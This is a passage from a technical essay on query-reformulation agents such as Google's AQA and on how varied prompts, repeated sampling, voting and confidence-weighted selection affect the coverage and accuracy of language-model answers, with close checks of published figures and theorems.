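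H = −Σₜ Σ_w p(w) log p(w),

where the inner sum runs over all the tokens w that could come next at position t, and p(w) is the probability of each given q₀ and the tokens already written. The complete objective is

average of [R(f(q)) − B(q₀)] + λH,

with B(q₀) treated as a fixed number and λ set to 0.001, which makes the push towards variety very gentle.

In *Learning Representations and Agents for Information Retrieval*, Nogueira (2019) also used REINFORCE to train a related agent, which rewrites search queries using words from the first results. As with the earlier agent, its probabilities became too concentrated in early experiments, so it stopped exploring new words, and adding an entropy term again fixed this. For the baseline, Nogueira trained a second network to predict the reward, which avoids sending extra queries to estimate an average.

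AQA's reinforcement learning ran for 100,000 steps of 64 questions each, a total of 6.4 million questions, or about 64 passes through the training clues. Waiting for BiDAF to answer took up most of the time. Training an outside agent this way would be expensive with a commercial model that charges for each query.

### The selector

The trained reformulator generates its 20 most probable rewordings of each question. To train the selector, Buck and colleagues sent 20 rewordings of every training and validation question to BiDAF. This gave about 2 million combinations of original question, rewording and answer.

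The researchers labelled each combination positive if the answer's F1 was higher than the average for the other rewordings of the same question, and negative otherwise. They left out questions for which all the rewordings scored the same, because a selector can't learn anything from them. This removed about half of the data, which means that for about half of the questions it made no difference which answer the agent picked.

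These labels show how an answer compares with the other answers to the same question, not whether it is correct. In the quiz example, "James Watt" is wrong but gets a positive label because its F1 is 0.67 and the other two answers average 0.5. When every answer to a question is poor, the best of them still counts as positive.

The selector is a small convolutional network, which picks up local patterns by sliding a three-word filter along the text. It separately reduces the original question, the rewording and the answer to 100 numbers each. A final part of the network uses these 300 numbers to estimate how likely the combination is to be above average. At test time, the agent returns the answer with the highest estimate. Two other kinds of network worked about equally well, and Buck and colleagues chose this one because it was fast.

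The selector isn't given the snippets, so it can't check an answer against the text BiDAF took it from. It has to rely on how plausible the answer is for the question and on any signs in the rewording that BiDAF will answer it well.

For comparison, Buck and colleagues tried two rules that need no training. Both use the confidence score that BiDAF returns with each answer. Under the voting rule, the agent adds up the scores for identical answers and returns the answer with the highest total. Under the highest-confidence rule, it returns the answer with the highest single score. Many black-box systems don't provide confidence scores, whereas the trained selector needs only text.

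### Where the gain came from

The table gives the scores for AQA and its partial versions. The figures for a perfect selector come from the July 2017 version of the paper.

| How the agent got its answer | Test F1 | Test exact match | Validation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question only | 34.6 | 28.6 | 37.9 |
| Single most probable rewording | 36.8 | 30.6 | 38.2 |
| 20 rewordings, voting | 39.3 | 33.3 | 40.5 |
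| 20 rewordings, highest confidence | 40.2 | 33.8 | 42.0 |
| 20 rewordings, trained selector | 45.6 | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| 20 rewordings, perfect selector | 54.3 | 46.6 | 56.0 |

The full agent raised F1 on the test questions from 34.6 to 45.6, a gain of 11.0 points, according to the table in the final paper. The paper's text gives the gain as 11.4 points, which doesn't match the table.

Replacing the original question with a single rewording accounts for 2.2 of the 11 points. The agent gains the other 8.8 only when it sends many rewordings and chooses among the answers. The method of choosing also matters, because with the same trained reformulator, the trained selector scored 5.4 points higher than the better of the two simple rules, which reached 40.2.

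Buck and colleagues also ran a version in which the reformulator had learned to paraphrase but had never received any reward from BiDAF. With a selector trained on its own answers, this version reached 42.9, which is 8.3 points above the score for the original questions and three quarters of the full gain. Reinforcement learning, with its policy gradients, baselines and entropy, added the remaining 2.7 points.

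Both ways of dividing up the gain attribute about a fifth to a quarter of it to better questions, and even that may be too high. On the validation set, the single rewording scored only 0.3 points higher than the original question. Buck and colleagues used the single best rewording's score on that set to decide when to stop training, which should, if anything, have raised the score. Both sets have more than 13,000 questions, so the difference between that 0.3-point gain and the 2.2-point gain on the test set is unlikely to be due to chance. The two sets contain clues from different years of the show, and the original wording did worse on the test years, which may have left more room for improvement.

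However, *ActiveQA*, the version that Google published in October 2018, includes a retrained reformulator that scores 42.5 F1 on the validation set without the trained selector. If that score comes from a single rewording, reinforcement learning improved the reformulator much more the second time. But the original agent scored nearly as high, 42.0, by trying 20 rewordings and choosing the answer with the highest confidence, and it is unclear from the code's instructions which method produced the 42.5. With its selector, the released agent scores about 47.5, almost the same as the 47.4 in the paper.

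### What the selector may have been doing

Part of the gain may have little to do with rewording, so these results don't prove that asking a question in 20 ways draws out information a system already has.

Combining several imperfect answers often helps, even without rewording the question. Seo and colleagues trained 12 copies of BiDAF that differed only in their random starting points, gave them all the same question and returned the answer with the highest total confidence, which is nearly the same rule as AQA's voting. This raised F1 on SQuAD from 77.3 to 81.1, a gain of 3.8 points. AQA's voting rule gained 4.7 points over the original question on SearchQA. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but the similar gains suggest that much of the benefit of voting comes from averaging out errors. Someone who can't retrain the system can't make 12 copies of it, but can get a similar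 variety of answers from one copy by rewording the question.

The selector was trained on the answers to about 100,000 quiz clues, so it may also have learned that *Jeopardy!* answers are usually short, often names, and of the type the clue asks for. A selector with that knowledge might have improved BiDAF's answers to the original question as well. BiDAF gives a probability to every possible stretch of text, so a trained selector could choose among its 20 best candidates for the original wording. The results table doesn't include this comparison, which would be the natural one for AQA, so it is unclear how many of the 8.8 points required different wordings and how many required only a list of candidates and a trained selector.

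Another part of the gain came from answers with less extra text. For the Cleveland Peninsula clue, BiDAF's answer to the original wording began with "alaska" and continued for more than a hundred words. Its F1 was 0.02, because a one-word reference that appears in an answer of n words gives an F1 of 2/(n + 1). One of AQA's rewordings returned just "alaska" and scored 1. BiDAF had found the right place in the text both times, and the rewording only changed where the answer ended. A person might have been satisfied with the long answer. Neither F1 nor exact match separates such cases from those where rewording led BiDAF to an answer it had missed, and Buck and colleagues do not report how common the first kind was.

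In other examples the rewording did change the substance of the answer. "utah jazz retired 12 jersey" brought back Karl Malone, but one of the agent's rewordings brought back John Stockton, which was correct. When asked where the German parliament met between 1949 and 1999, BiDAF answered Berlin to the original wording and Bonn to a rewording. The selector chose wrongly in both cases. Malone and Stockton are both basketball players and Berlin and Bonn are both German cities, so a selector that uses only the question and the answer has little information to tell them apart. Its error is harder to explain on a clue about the building material that came from ancient quarries near Athens, where it chose "parthenon" over "marble" even though the Parthenon is not a material.

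The rewordings behind these correct answers were themselves garbled English, which the agent had learned because BiDAF rewarded it.

### How much a better selector could have gained

A perfect selector would score 46.6% on exact match for the test questions, as the table shows, and this score equals the coverage. The original question alone scored 28.6%, and the trained selector scored 38.7%. The trained selector therefore gained 10.1 of the 18 percentage points available, a little over half.

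That compares well with the selection methods that Brown and colleagues tried on mathematics problems, which hardly improved as coverage rose towards 100%. AQA's task was easier in one respect, because it had 20 answers per question to choose from rather than 10,000, and many of them were the same.

AQA's selector achieved between 47% and 57% of the possible gain in F1, depending on which published figure for the perfect selector is right. *Learning to Coordinate Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents for Diverse Query Reformulation* (Nogueira, Bulian and Ciaramita, 2018) gives the perfect selector 53.8 F1 on the test set instead of 54.3. The final version of the AQA paper gives only approximate scores for it, near 50 on exact match and close to 58 on F1.

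Nogueira and colleagues also replaced the single reformulator with ten, which produced more varied rewordings and raised the agent's test score to 49.0. When they removed the original question from the pool, the score fell by about one point, so most of the gain did not depend on returning to the original wording.

### The comparison with people

Buck, Bulian and colleagues claim in the companion paper that AQA closed 66% of the gap between BiDAF and human performance. This matches the exact-match scores, which were 28.6% for BiDAF, 38.7% for AQA and 43.9% for people. AQA's gain of 10.1 points is 66% of the 15.3-point gap.

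The human score comes from an experiment by Dunn and colleagues. They recruited 13 master's students in data science, showed them clues with the search snippets and had them click on the words that formed the answer. Each student had up to 40 minutes and answered 47 questions on average. Only one of the two groups worked on the full mixture of single-word and longer answers that AQA faced. That group averaged 43.85%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between students, so AQA's score was well within the range of individual students' scores. Dunn and colleagues had expected people to do much better, and they suspected that the broken-up snippets and tiredness had lowered their scores.

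These students also had an F1 of 57.62, which the table in the AQA paper leaves out. BiDAF's F1 was 23 points lower, and AQA closed 11 points of that gap, or 48%.

F1 is arguably the fairer measure here. The students' F1 was almost 14 points higher than their exact match, while AQA's was only 7 points higher. The students seem to have more often clicked one word too many or too few, which exact match counts as wrong, whereas BiDAF had learned from the training answers how long a *Jeopardy!* answer should be. So AQA closed much of the gap to tired students reading snippets, but the 66% makes it look closer to human understanding than it was.

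### Using the training questions three times

BiDAF, the reformulator and the selector were trained, in that order, on the same 99,820 clues. Because BiDAF had already been trained on the correct answers to these clues, it would do better on them than on new ones, and a selector that learned from its answers could have overestimated its accuracy on new clues.

Buck and colleagues checked this by comparing scores on the training and test questions. BiDAF alone scored 3.4 F1 points higher on the training questions, and the full agent scored 3.9 points higher. The two additional rounds of training widened the gap by only half a point, which is small next to a gain of 11. In the table, the agent also gained more on the test questions (11.0 points) than on the validation questions (9.5 points), whereas an agent that had merely memorised its material should have gained less on clues it had never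 seen.

The check used new clues from the same quiz, and the same copy of BiDAF answered them. The reformulator had adapted to BiDAF over 6.4 million training examples, so its rewordings may not help another system.

### How soon better systems overtook it

Rewording improved BiDAF by about a third, but better answering systems raised scores on SearchQA much more. Nogueira and colleagues list three systems from 2017 and 2018 with test scores of 55.3, 60.6 and 64.5 F1, all above the 54.3 that AQA would have reached with a perfect selector. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 69.1 with the original clues, and the rewording agent with ten reformulators did not improve on that score.

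## Which rewordings help

A *Jeopardy!* clue about Leo Tolstoy reads "Gandhi was deeply influenced by this count who wrote 'War and Peace'". SearchQA reduces the clue to keywords, and AQA's trained reformulator turned those into "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" On the test clues, BiDAF's answers were slightly better, on average, for rewordings like this one than for the clues themselves.

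*Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018) compares about 12,000 clues with the reformulator's top rewording of each, before and after the reformulator learned from BiDAF's answers.

| | Stripped clue | Rewording before | Rewording after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace | Who influenced count wrote war? | What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace? |
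| Average length in words | 9.6 | 6.3 | 11.9 |
| Average uses of each word | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.2 |

The training made the reformulator's rewordings much less grammatical. A separate language model estimated that the early rewordings were 50% more probable as text than the stripped clues, and that the later ones were less probable than either. So the reformulator could turn keywords into fairly fluent questions, but it stopped once its reward depended only on BiDAF's answers.

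Buck and colleagues report that 99.8% of the later rewordings begin with "What is name", but they also count 165 with other openings, so the share may be nearer 98.6%. None of the clues begin that way, and only nine of the early rewordings do. Buck and colleagues guess that the phrase became common because nearly every answer is the name of something.

Other changes look more purposeful. The later rewordings repeat words, use rarer words than the clues, and often change a word's form, usually to the singular. A clue about a humorous poem that "bears" the name of an Irish port became "What is name is name humorous poem poem bear city city?" Some rewordings contain invented words, such as "densey" for "dense", which BiDAF can still use because it processes spelling.

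Search engines have used similar techniques for decades. They give more weight to rare and repeated words, and they reduce words to stems so that "bear" also matches "bears". Buck and colleagues therefore suspect that BiDAF works more like a search engine than a reader. If it mostly looks for the snippet that best matches the question, improving the match helps it more than making sure the question makes sense.

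This fits the way BiDAF compares words, but Buck and colleagues did not remove the odd features one at a time to see which mattered. The reward did not measure fluency, so nothing in training discouraged odd wording that did not help, and "What is name" may be an example.

### Strange prompts and newer models

Repeating the prompt also helps some language models. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven popular models of early 2025 an input containing the whole prompt twice in a row. When the models answered without reasoning first, accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and fell significantly in none (with a lenient threshold of p < 0.1). Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help. The most striking gain was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's rise from 21% to 97% at finding the 25th name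 in a list of 50, a task the researchers designed to show the effect.

The cause is probably different from the one in BiDAF. These language models process text from left to right, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. When the question is repeated, every word in the second copy can draw on the entire question. BiDAF does not have this limitation, and repeating a word there more likely gave that word extra weight.

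The benefit of repeating the prompt mostly disappears when a model reasons before it answers. With step-by-step reasoning, repetition helped significantly in 5 of 28 combinations and hurt in one. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning models often begin by repeating parts of the question anyway. The effect also varies between models. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test in 43 languages, repetition helped a GPT model without reasoning but had no effect on Claude Haiku.

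Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, studied strings that look like nonsense to people but have a usable meaning for several different models. Their analysis suggests that the models filter out the noise and infer the meaning from the words that remain. Models trained on garbled instructions did about as well as those trained on normal ones, so the garbling brought no advantage.

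Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Spurious Prompts* that an odd prompt can beat a sensible one. They searched for fluent instructions unrelated to the task, built around a persona, a ritual or a tone of voice. They scored 24 candidates on questions with known answers, kept the best five, had a language model write 24 variations on those and repeated this for three rounds. With the winning instructions, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% on seven tests, compared with 68.0% for prompts that an optimiser had tailored to each test. Results on three smaller models were mixed. On two, the irrelevant instructions scored slightly below the best ordinary prompt. On the third, they averaged 57.8%, well above the best ordinary prompt (49.4%) but slightly below the optimiser's prompts (58.1%).

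The larger model's result looks less impressive next to its scores with ordinary prompts. With two of them, it solved only 47% and 54% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, while Faghih and colleagues measured 63% for Qwen-3 0.6B, a far smaller and older model. Something other than arithmetic probably lowered the larger model's scores, such as replies that ran too long or gave the answer in the wrong form. The search may have found instructions that avoided these faults.

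So language models can tolerate strange wording, and some benefit from repetition. But none of these experiments shows that a modern model answers a garbled question better than a clear one, and none covers the strongest models of late 2026. An agent that questions such a model has little reason to imitate AQA's garbled wording.

### Ten reformulators instead of one

Another weakness of AQA's rewordings was that many were nearly the same. For a clue about a drink whose name means "daisy" in Spanish, the top five rewordings were all close to "What name drink blended rocks mean daisy spanish?" BiDAF answered each with "margarita tequila daisy" or a slightly longer version, so most of those queries were wasted.

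Nogueira and colleagues got more varied rewordings by splitting the training clues at random into ten equal parts and training a separate reformulator on each. They still trained the selector on all the clues. For comparison, they trained ten reformulators on all the clues, differing only in their random starting points.

| Agent | Word overlap between rewordings | Perfect selector, test F1 | Trained selector, test F1 |
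|---|---|---|---|
| One reformulator (AQA) | 66.4 | 53.8 | 45.6 |
| Ten, each trained on all the clues | 29.5 | 58.7 | 48.4 |
| Ten, each trained on a tenth of the clues | 14.2 | 61.5 | 49.0 |

The overlap is the average cosine similarity between the word counts of two rewordings of the same clue, measured on the validation set. It is 100 if they use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. The agents rank in the same order on three other measures of variety.

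With less overlap, the best answer in the pool improved, raising the perfect selector's F1 by 7.7 points, from 53.8 to 61.5. Using ten reformulators added 4.9 of these points, and splitting the data added the other 2.8. The trained selector's F1 rose by 3.4 points, less than half as much, and only 0.6 of those came from the split. When Nogueira and colleagues gave ten times as much training to the ten reformulators that had all the clues, the trained selector reached 50.5, higher than the agent with the most variety.

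The size of the split's effect on the validation set is unclear. In the paper's main results, the perfect selector scores 66.8 with the split and 61.2 without it, but the table on variety gives 61.3 with the split, which would mean almost no benefit. The 61.3 is probably a copying error, because both scores in that row match the main results for the agent with extra training.

Ten networks also have ten times as many parameters as one, and Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of this from the effect of variety. Their document-search tests do help show whether the selector was responsible for the gain. The task was to find the Wikipedia page whose title answers a *Jeopardy!* clue, and a system that always ranked the right page first would score 100. A single reformulator scored 15.0. Adding a selector to re-rank its results raised this to 21.2,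 and sampling 20 rewordings from the same reformulator raised it only to 21.5. Ten reformulators with the same kind of selector scored 29.7, so the selector accounts for only part of the gain.

The rewordings from the ten reformulators are as garbled as AQA's, and often vaguer. A vague rewording can work, as when "Where is name drink??" returned exactly "margarita", but it can also omit what the question asked for. One clue asked which manufacturer made two of Bill Gates's cars, the 959 and the 911. AQA's near-copies of the clue all got the right answer, Porsche. The more varied agent sent "The model?" and "What is bill gates model?", among others, and its five top-scored rewordings returned only "bill gates" and "sports car".

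### Why varied prompts fail less often

Repeated sampling gives an agent many attempts at one wording, and it can run into a ceiling. If a single attempt at a question succeeds with probability θ, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Different questions have different values of θ. As *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves, coverage is then lower than the average success rate suggests:

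coverage = 1 − average of (1 − θ)ⁿ < 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ,

where s is the average of θ over the questions. Suppose s is 50%. If every question had a θ of 50%, ten attempts would give a coverage of 99.9%. If half of the questions always succeed and the other half never do, coverage stays at 50% however often the agent asks.

θ describes a question in one particular wording, so a question with a θ of zero may still be answerable in another. In an invented example, half of the questions on a test can be answered only in wording A and the other half only in wording B, and each attempt in the right wording succeeds half the time. Ten attempts with wording A leave 50.05% of the questions unsolved. If the agent instead picks A or B at random each time, an attempt has a 3/4 chance of failing on any given question, and ten attempts leave only (3/4)¹⁰, or 5.6%, unsolved.

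Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, turn this idea into a theorem about coverage after N attempts. The theorem rests on two hypotheses about the pool of prompts:

- **Dispersion.** The prompts have different chances of failing on the same question. For any question that at least one of them can solve, the logarithm of the failure probability differs from its average over the prompts by at least some amount μ, on average.
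- **Fidelity.** No prompt in the pool is much worse than the original overall. If the agent used it for all N attempts, the share of unsolved questions would be at most 1 + ε times the share with the original prompt, where ε is less than 1.

Write S(N) for the share of questions left unsolved after N attempts with the same prompt and V(N) for the share left unsolved with varied prompts. S(∞) and V(∞) are the shares that no number of attempts would solve. The theorem states that

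V(N) ≤ V(∞) + [S(N) − S(∞)] / (1 + C_N),

where C_N grows at least in proportion to μ²N / (1 + ε), and V(∞) is no larger than S(∞). In words, varied prompts leave fewer questions permanently out of reach, and they close in on the reachable ones faster.

The expression for C_N also contains a trade-off. A larger μ helps, so the prompts should differ enough to change what the system does, which near-copies of a question rarely do. But prompts that differ so much that the answers get worse, such as "The model?", raise ε, which hurts.

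The bound as printed is too strong, however, and the invented example is a counterexample. It satisfies both hypotheses, since A and B have different failure rates on every question and do equally well overall. With ten attempts, S(10) − S(∞) is 0.05% and V(∞) is zero, so the theorem implies that the unsolved share is below 0.05%, but it is 5.6%. The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which subtracts all the questions that the original prompt can never solve. That includes questions that another prompt could solve, but varied prompts also need several attempts to solve those.

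It is still true that, on any question, an agent that picks a prompt at random for each attempt is no more likely to fail N times in a row than one that picks a prompt at random once and keeps it. Together with fidelity, this means that V(N) is at most (1 + ε) × S(N), and it can be far lower when different questions need different prompts. So the advice about the trade-off still stands, but the theorem doesn't establish how fast the gains arrive. Varying the prompt doesn't beat using a single prompt that suits every question, but it protects an agent that doesn't know which prompt that is.

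All of this concerns coverage, and Wang and colleagues found no consistent gain from variety when a majority vote chose the answer.

### How far to stray from the question

To test the trade-off, Wang and colleagues added five kinds of text to mathematics and programming problems and gave GPT-4o-mini 40 attempts at each problem. From least to most similar to the problem, the additions were:

1. tips for flavouring baked goods
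2. general advice on how to study or approach a difficult task
3. ideas for solving the problem, without the full solution
4. a restatement of the problem in other words
5. an exact copy of the problem.

Coverage was highest with the solution ideas and fell off on both sides. The baking tips and the exact copy brought no improvement and sometimes lowered coverage. (Leviathan and colleagues' gains from repetition don't contradict this, because they measured the accuracy of single answers. An exact copy adds no variety to a set of 40 attempts.)

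Wang and colleagues see the peak as the balance that their theory predicts, but part of it could have a simpler explanation. Ideas such as using the Pythagorean theorem are advice on the solution, which can help even if every attempt gets the same advice. In another experiment, they gave GPT-4o-mini ideas from the older GPT-3.5-turbo for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems. Coverage was noticeably lower when all the attempts at a problem shared one idea than when they drew on 50 or 100 different ones. Variety therefore helped beyond the advice itself, although a single idea can also be bad and mislead every attempt.

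Adding irrelevant variety to the prompt does not help. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, GPT-4o-mini solved 82.1% within 100 attempts using the plain prompt. Adding lines from "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, gave 81.6%, and assigning the model different roles, such as "innovator" or "perfectionist", gave 82.6%. Only instructions to write the program in different styles clearly helped, raising the figure to 89.9% and making the programs less alike.

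### Rewording compared with asking again

Language models made reformulators much easier to build, because a model can reword a question without special training. In *Rephrase and Respond* (2023), an early example, Deng and colleagues had a language model restate and expand a question before answering it, producing one rewording and one answer. Restating the question first is now partly redundant, because reasoning models often do it in their own working. Wang and colleagues instead used restatement to get many versions of a question and a separate answer to each.

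They compared this with repeated sampling on HumanEval, allowing ten attempts per problem either way. Each rewording replaced the original problem. These are the relative increases in coverage over asking the same question ten times:

| Model | Gain from rewording |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.7% |

If repeated sampling solved 85% of the problems, a relative gain of 8.5% would be about 7 percentage points, or 12 of the 164 problems. Translating the problems into Chinese and back gave GPT-4o-mini a gain of 5.7%. Duboue and Chu-Carroll used a similar method with other languages in 2006.

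These are the most direct measurements of what rewording adds to repeated sampling, but they probably overstate it. For each model, Wang and colleagues tried rewordings written by the model itself, by another model, and by a group of four models, and the table shows the best of the three results. Where another model wrote the rewordings, it may have passed on some of its own knowledge. The budget of ten attempts also excludes the calls used to write the rewordings. Wang and colleagues did count the tokens spent on writing solution ideas, and found that varied prompts still solved more problems than repeated sampling for the same total, but they don't report that comparison for rewordings.

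The advantage also shrinks as models improve. Wang and colleagues gave three sizes of Qwen2.5 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem, with these results:

| Parameters | Same prompt | Prompts varied by the model itself | Prompts varied by four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 90.9% | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| 32 billion | 94.5% | 95.7% | 97.6% |
| 72 billion | 96.3% | 96.3% | 98.2% |

The largest model gained nothing from its own variations but solved about three more problems with the group's. However, it started with only six unsolved problems, so the test could not have shown a large gain. Harder problems would be needed to tell whether strong models really benefit less.

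On multiple-choice questions, even a large gain in coverage can be weak evidence that a rewording helps. On MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options per question, adding varied solution ideas raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage after 100 attempts from 78.5% to 87.0%. But random guessing among ten options would reach almost 100% coverage in that many attempts. Any change that spreads the model's choices over more options therefore raises coverage, even if it doesn't help the model work out the answer. HumanEval provides much better evidence, because a program has to pass a set of tests and a random guess almost never will.

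### Higher temperature and different first words

Raising the temperature is a simpler way to get different answers, and an agent should try it before building a reformulator. Wang and colleagues compared rewording with repeated sampling at a fairly low temperature, 0.6. In a separate experiment on HumanEval, they ran GPT-4o-mini at five temperatures from 0 to 1.4, with 100 attempts per problem, and repeated sampling improved as the temperature rose. With each method at its best temperature, instructions to program in different styles beat repeated sampling by 2.6%, about four problems, and solution ideas beat it by 1.3%. This experiment did not include rewordings, so part of their 6.5% to 13.7% advantage might disappear if repeated sampling were run at a better temperature.

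Raising the temperature also has limits. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) tested Qwen3-4B at 12 temperatures on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests. Coverage after 100 attempts was 85.1% at a temperature of 0.8 and peaked at 91.0% at 2.6, which a commercial model's interface may not allow. Coverage dropped steeply close to 3.0, as the model began to sample nonsensical tokens.

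Repeated answers may be so similar partly because of how reasoning models learn. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on problems that start with a choice between two paths, using worked solutions that didn't explain the choice. With more training, single attempts became more accurate, but coverage over many attempts fell because the models had become confident in one path, whether it was right or wrong. When the researchers added a short reason for each choice to the solutions, coverage stayed high.

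In larger reasoning models, the first word of the reply can determine how the model goes on to answer. Nguyen and colleagues asked a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 for the capital of Greece. When they made its reasoning start with "The", it answered Athens in two sentences. With "Okay", it reasoned its way to the wrong answer, Thessaloniki. On additions in unfamiliar number bases, where checking the work helps, starting with "Okay" improved accuracy by up to 60%.

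A further experiment compared drawing the first token of each reply at random from the model's eight most probable choices with sampling at a temperature of 1.3. It used school arithmetic problems and two models of at most about a billion parameters. Early in training, varying the first token was clearly better, with coverage after eight attempts of 73% against 62% for one model and 34% against 26% for the other. By the last stage of training the lead had shrunk to one or two percentage points, and with 64 attempts the two methods were about level.

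An agent that can only send questions cannot choose the first token of the model's reply. It could ask the model to start with a certain word, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test that.

An agent that can only exchange text with the system can still show it its earlier answers and ask for a different one. Fithian and colleagues used this to produce training data. They gave Qwen3-4B a programming problem along with all its previous solutions and asked for another approach. They measured variety by how much of one correct program's structure would have to change to turn it into another, on a scale from 0 to 1. On HumanEval+, ordinary repeated sampling scored 0.07, sampling at the best temperature scored 0.18, and asking for a different approach scored 0.40.

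Fithian and colleagues then trained the model on these solutions, which raised its coverage to 96.0%. An outside agent can't train the model, so it would need to know the coverage of the original sequences, which they don't report. In sequences of 20 solutions, accuracy fell from 79% on the first attempt to 62% on the last.

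## Choosing among the answers without knowing the right one

However varied its rewordings are, the agent still has to return one answer, and it has no answer key. These are the usual ways to choose:

| Selector | What it needs | Rule | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The answers | Return the most frequent answer | The system often makes the same mistake |
| Confidence-weighted vote | The answers and their probabilities | Add up the probabilities of identical answers and return the highest total | The probabilities reflect length or style more than correctness |
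| Highest confidence | The answers and their probabilities | Return the answer with the highest single probability | One confident error beats many correct answers |
| Trained scorer | The question, the answers and earlier questions with known answers | Return the answer with the highest score | The scorer has too little information, or the subject is new to it |
| Language model as judge | The question and each answer | Return one of the answers that the judge accepts | Plausible wrong answers pass |
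| The system's own choice | The question and a list of its answers | Ask the system to pick one | It repeats the error it made before |
| Unit tests or proof checker | An answer that a program can run or check | Return an answer that passes | Tests miss errors, and most questions have no such check |

A judge, a set of tests or a proof checker may also reject every answer, and then the agent returns nothing.

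### Majority vote

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) made voting a standard method for language models. Wang and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning and answer 40 times for each question, with some randomness, and took the most common final answer regardless of the reasoning. With PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% for a single reply without randomness to 74.4%. A weak model with 20 billion parameters gained less, going from 4.1% to 7.3%.

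The method relies on correct reasoning leading to the same answer while mistakes lead to many different ones. The correct answer can then win with far fewer than half of the votes. The agent also has to recognise when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but harder for free text, where "watt" and "the watt" should count as one answer and "James Watt" as another.

Wang and colleagues, whose theorem on varied prompts concerns coverage, also state what happens to a vote as the number of attempts grows without limit. Take a single question with the correct answer y*, and let p(y) be the probability that one attempt returns the answer y. If the attempts are independent:

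- coverage approaches 100% if p(y*) is above zero;
- the accuracy of a majority vote approaches 100% only if y* is the most probable answer.

The proof for coverage uses the probability that all N attempts miss y*, which is (1 − p(y*))ᴺ. As N grows, this probability shrinks to zero if p(y*) is above zero and stays at 1 if p(y*) is zero.

For the vote, each answer's share approaches its probability by the law of large numbers. Suppose y* is the most probable answer and leads the runner-up by δ. Once every share is less than δ/2 from its probability, y* has more than p(y*) − δ/2 of the votes and every other answer has less than p(y*) − δ + δ/2 = p(y*) − δ/2, so y* wins. The chance that all the shares are this close approaches 1 as N grows, given finitely many possible answers, which a maximum reply length guarantees. If a wrong answer is instead more probable than y*, the same argument shows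 that it ends up with more votes, so the accuracy approaches zero.

The published wording also covers the case where y* ties for first place, but it is slightly wrong there. If two answers tie for most probable, each wins about half the time however many votes there are, so accuracy approaches 50%.

Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.3 and two wrong answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. With ten attempts, the coverage, or the chance that at least one attempt is correct, is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. But a vote over those attempts, with ties broken at random, yields the correct answer only 25% of the time, compared with 30% from asking once. With 1,000 attempts, the more probable wrong answer gets about 400 votes and the correct one about 300. The standard deviation of that gap is only about 26 votes, so the wrong answer almost always wins.

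Rewording can help a vote because it changes these probabilities. If the agent picks a wording at random for each attempt, each answer's expected share of the votes is its average probability across the wordings. Suppose a second wording gives the same three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Using both wordings equally often gives averages of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35, so the vote now settles on the correct answer. A different second wording could just as easily push a correct answer out of first place. This may be why varied prompts brought no consistent gain under voting in Wang and colleagues' experiments, even though they raised coverage.

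The limit result also explains why voting stopped improving in *Large Language Monkeys*, where every selection method it tested levelled off at around 100 attempts per problem. By then, the leading answer to most questions is settled, and a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts raises coverage without affecting the vote.

### Weighting the votes by confidence

A system that reports probabilities gives the agent more to work with than a count. Wang, Wei and colleagues tried several ways of using them with PaLM. For a reply of K tokens, they computed either the probability of the whole reply or a version adjusted for length,

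exp[(1/K) × Σ log P(token k)],

where P(token k) is the probability the model gave to the k-th token after seeing everything before it. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They then either added up these numbers for identical answers or averaged them.

| Rule | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 56.5% | 79.0% |
| Majority vote | 74.4% | 86.6% |
| Sum, adjusted for length | 74.1% | 86.8% |
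| Sum, not adjusted | 59.9% | 76.2% |
| Average, adjusted for length | 22.1% | 40.5% |

(SVAMP is another set of arithmetic word problems.)

The length-adjusted sum does about as well as the plain vote because the adjusted probabilities are all close together, so every reply has nearly the same weight. Without the adjustment, long replies get very little weight, because multiplying more probabilities gives a smaller number.

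The poor results for averaging suggest that choosing the most confident answer may also work poorly, although Wang, Wei and colleagues did not test that rule. Averaging ignores how often an answer occurs, so a wrong answer that occurs once can beat a correct one that occurs 30 times if its average probability is slightly higher. Choosing the single most confident answer has the same weakness.

In AQA, by contrast, choosing the answer with the highest confidence did slightly better than voting. One likely reason is that BiDAF assigns probabilities to the answer itself, while PaLM assigns them to the whole written solution, where they depend largely on how predictable the phrasing is. An agent should therefore use questions with known answers to check whether a system's confidence is related to its accuracy.

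### Trained scorers and the BERT case

A scorer trained on questions with known answers can, in principle, pick out a correct answer that occurs only once among the candidates. Examples include AQA's selector, which is small, and the larger reward models that rate language models' replies.

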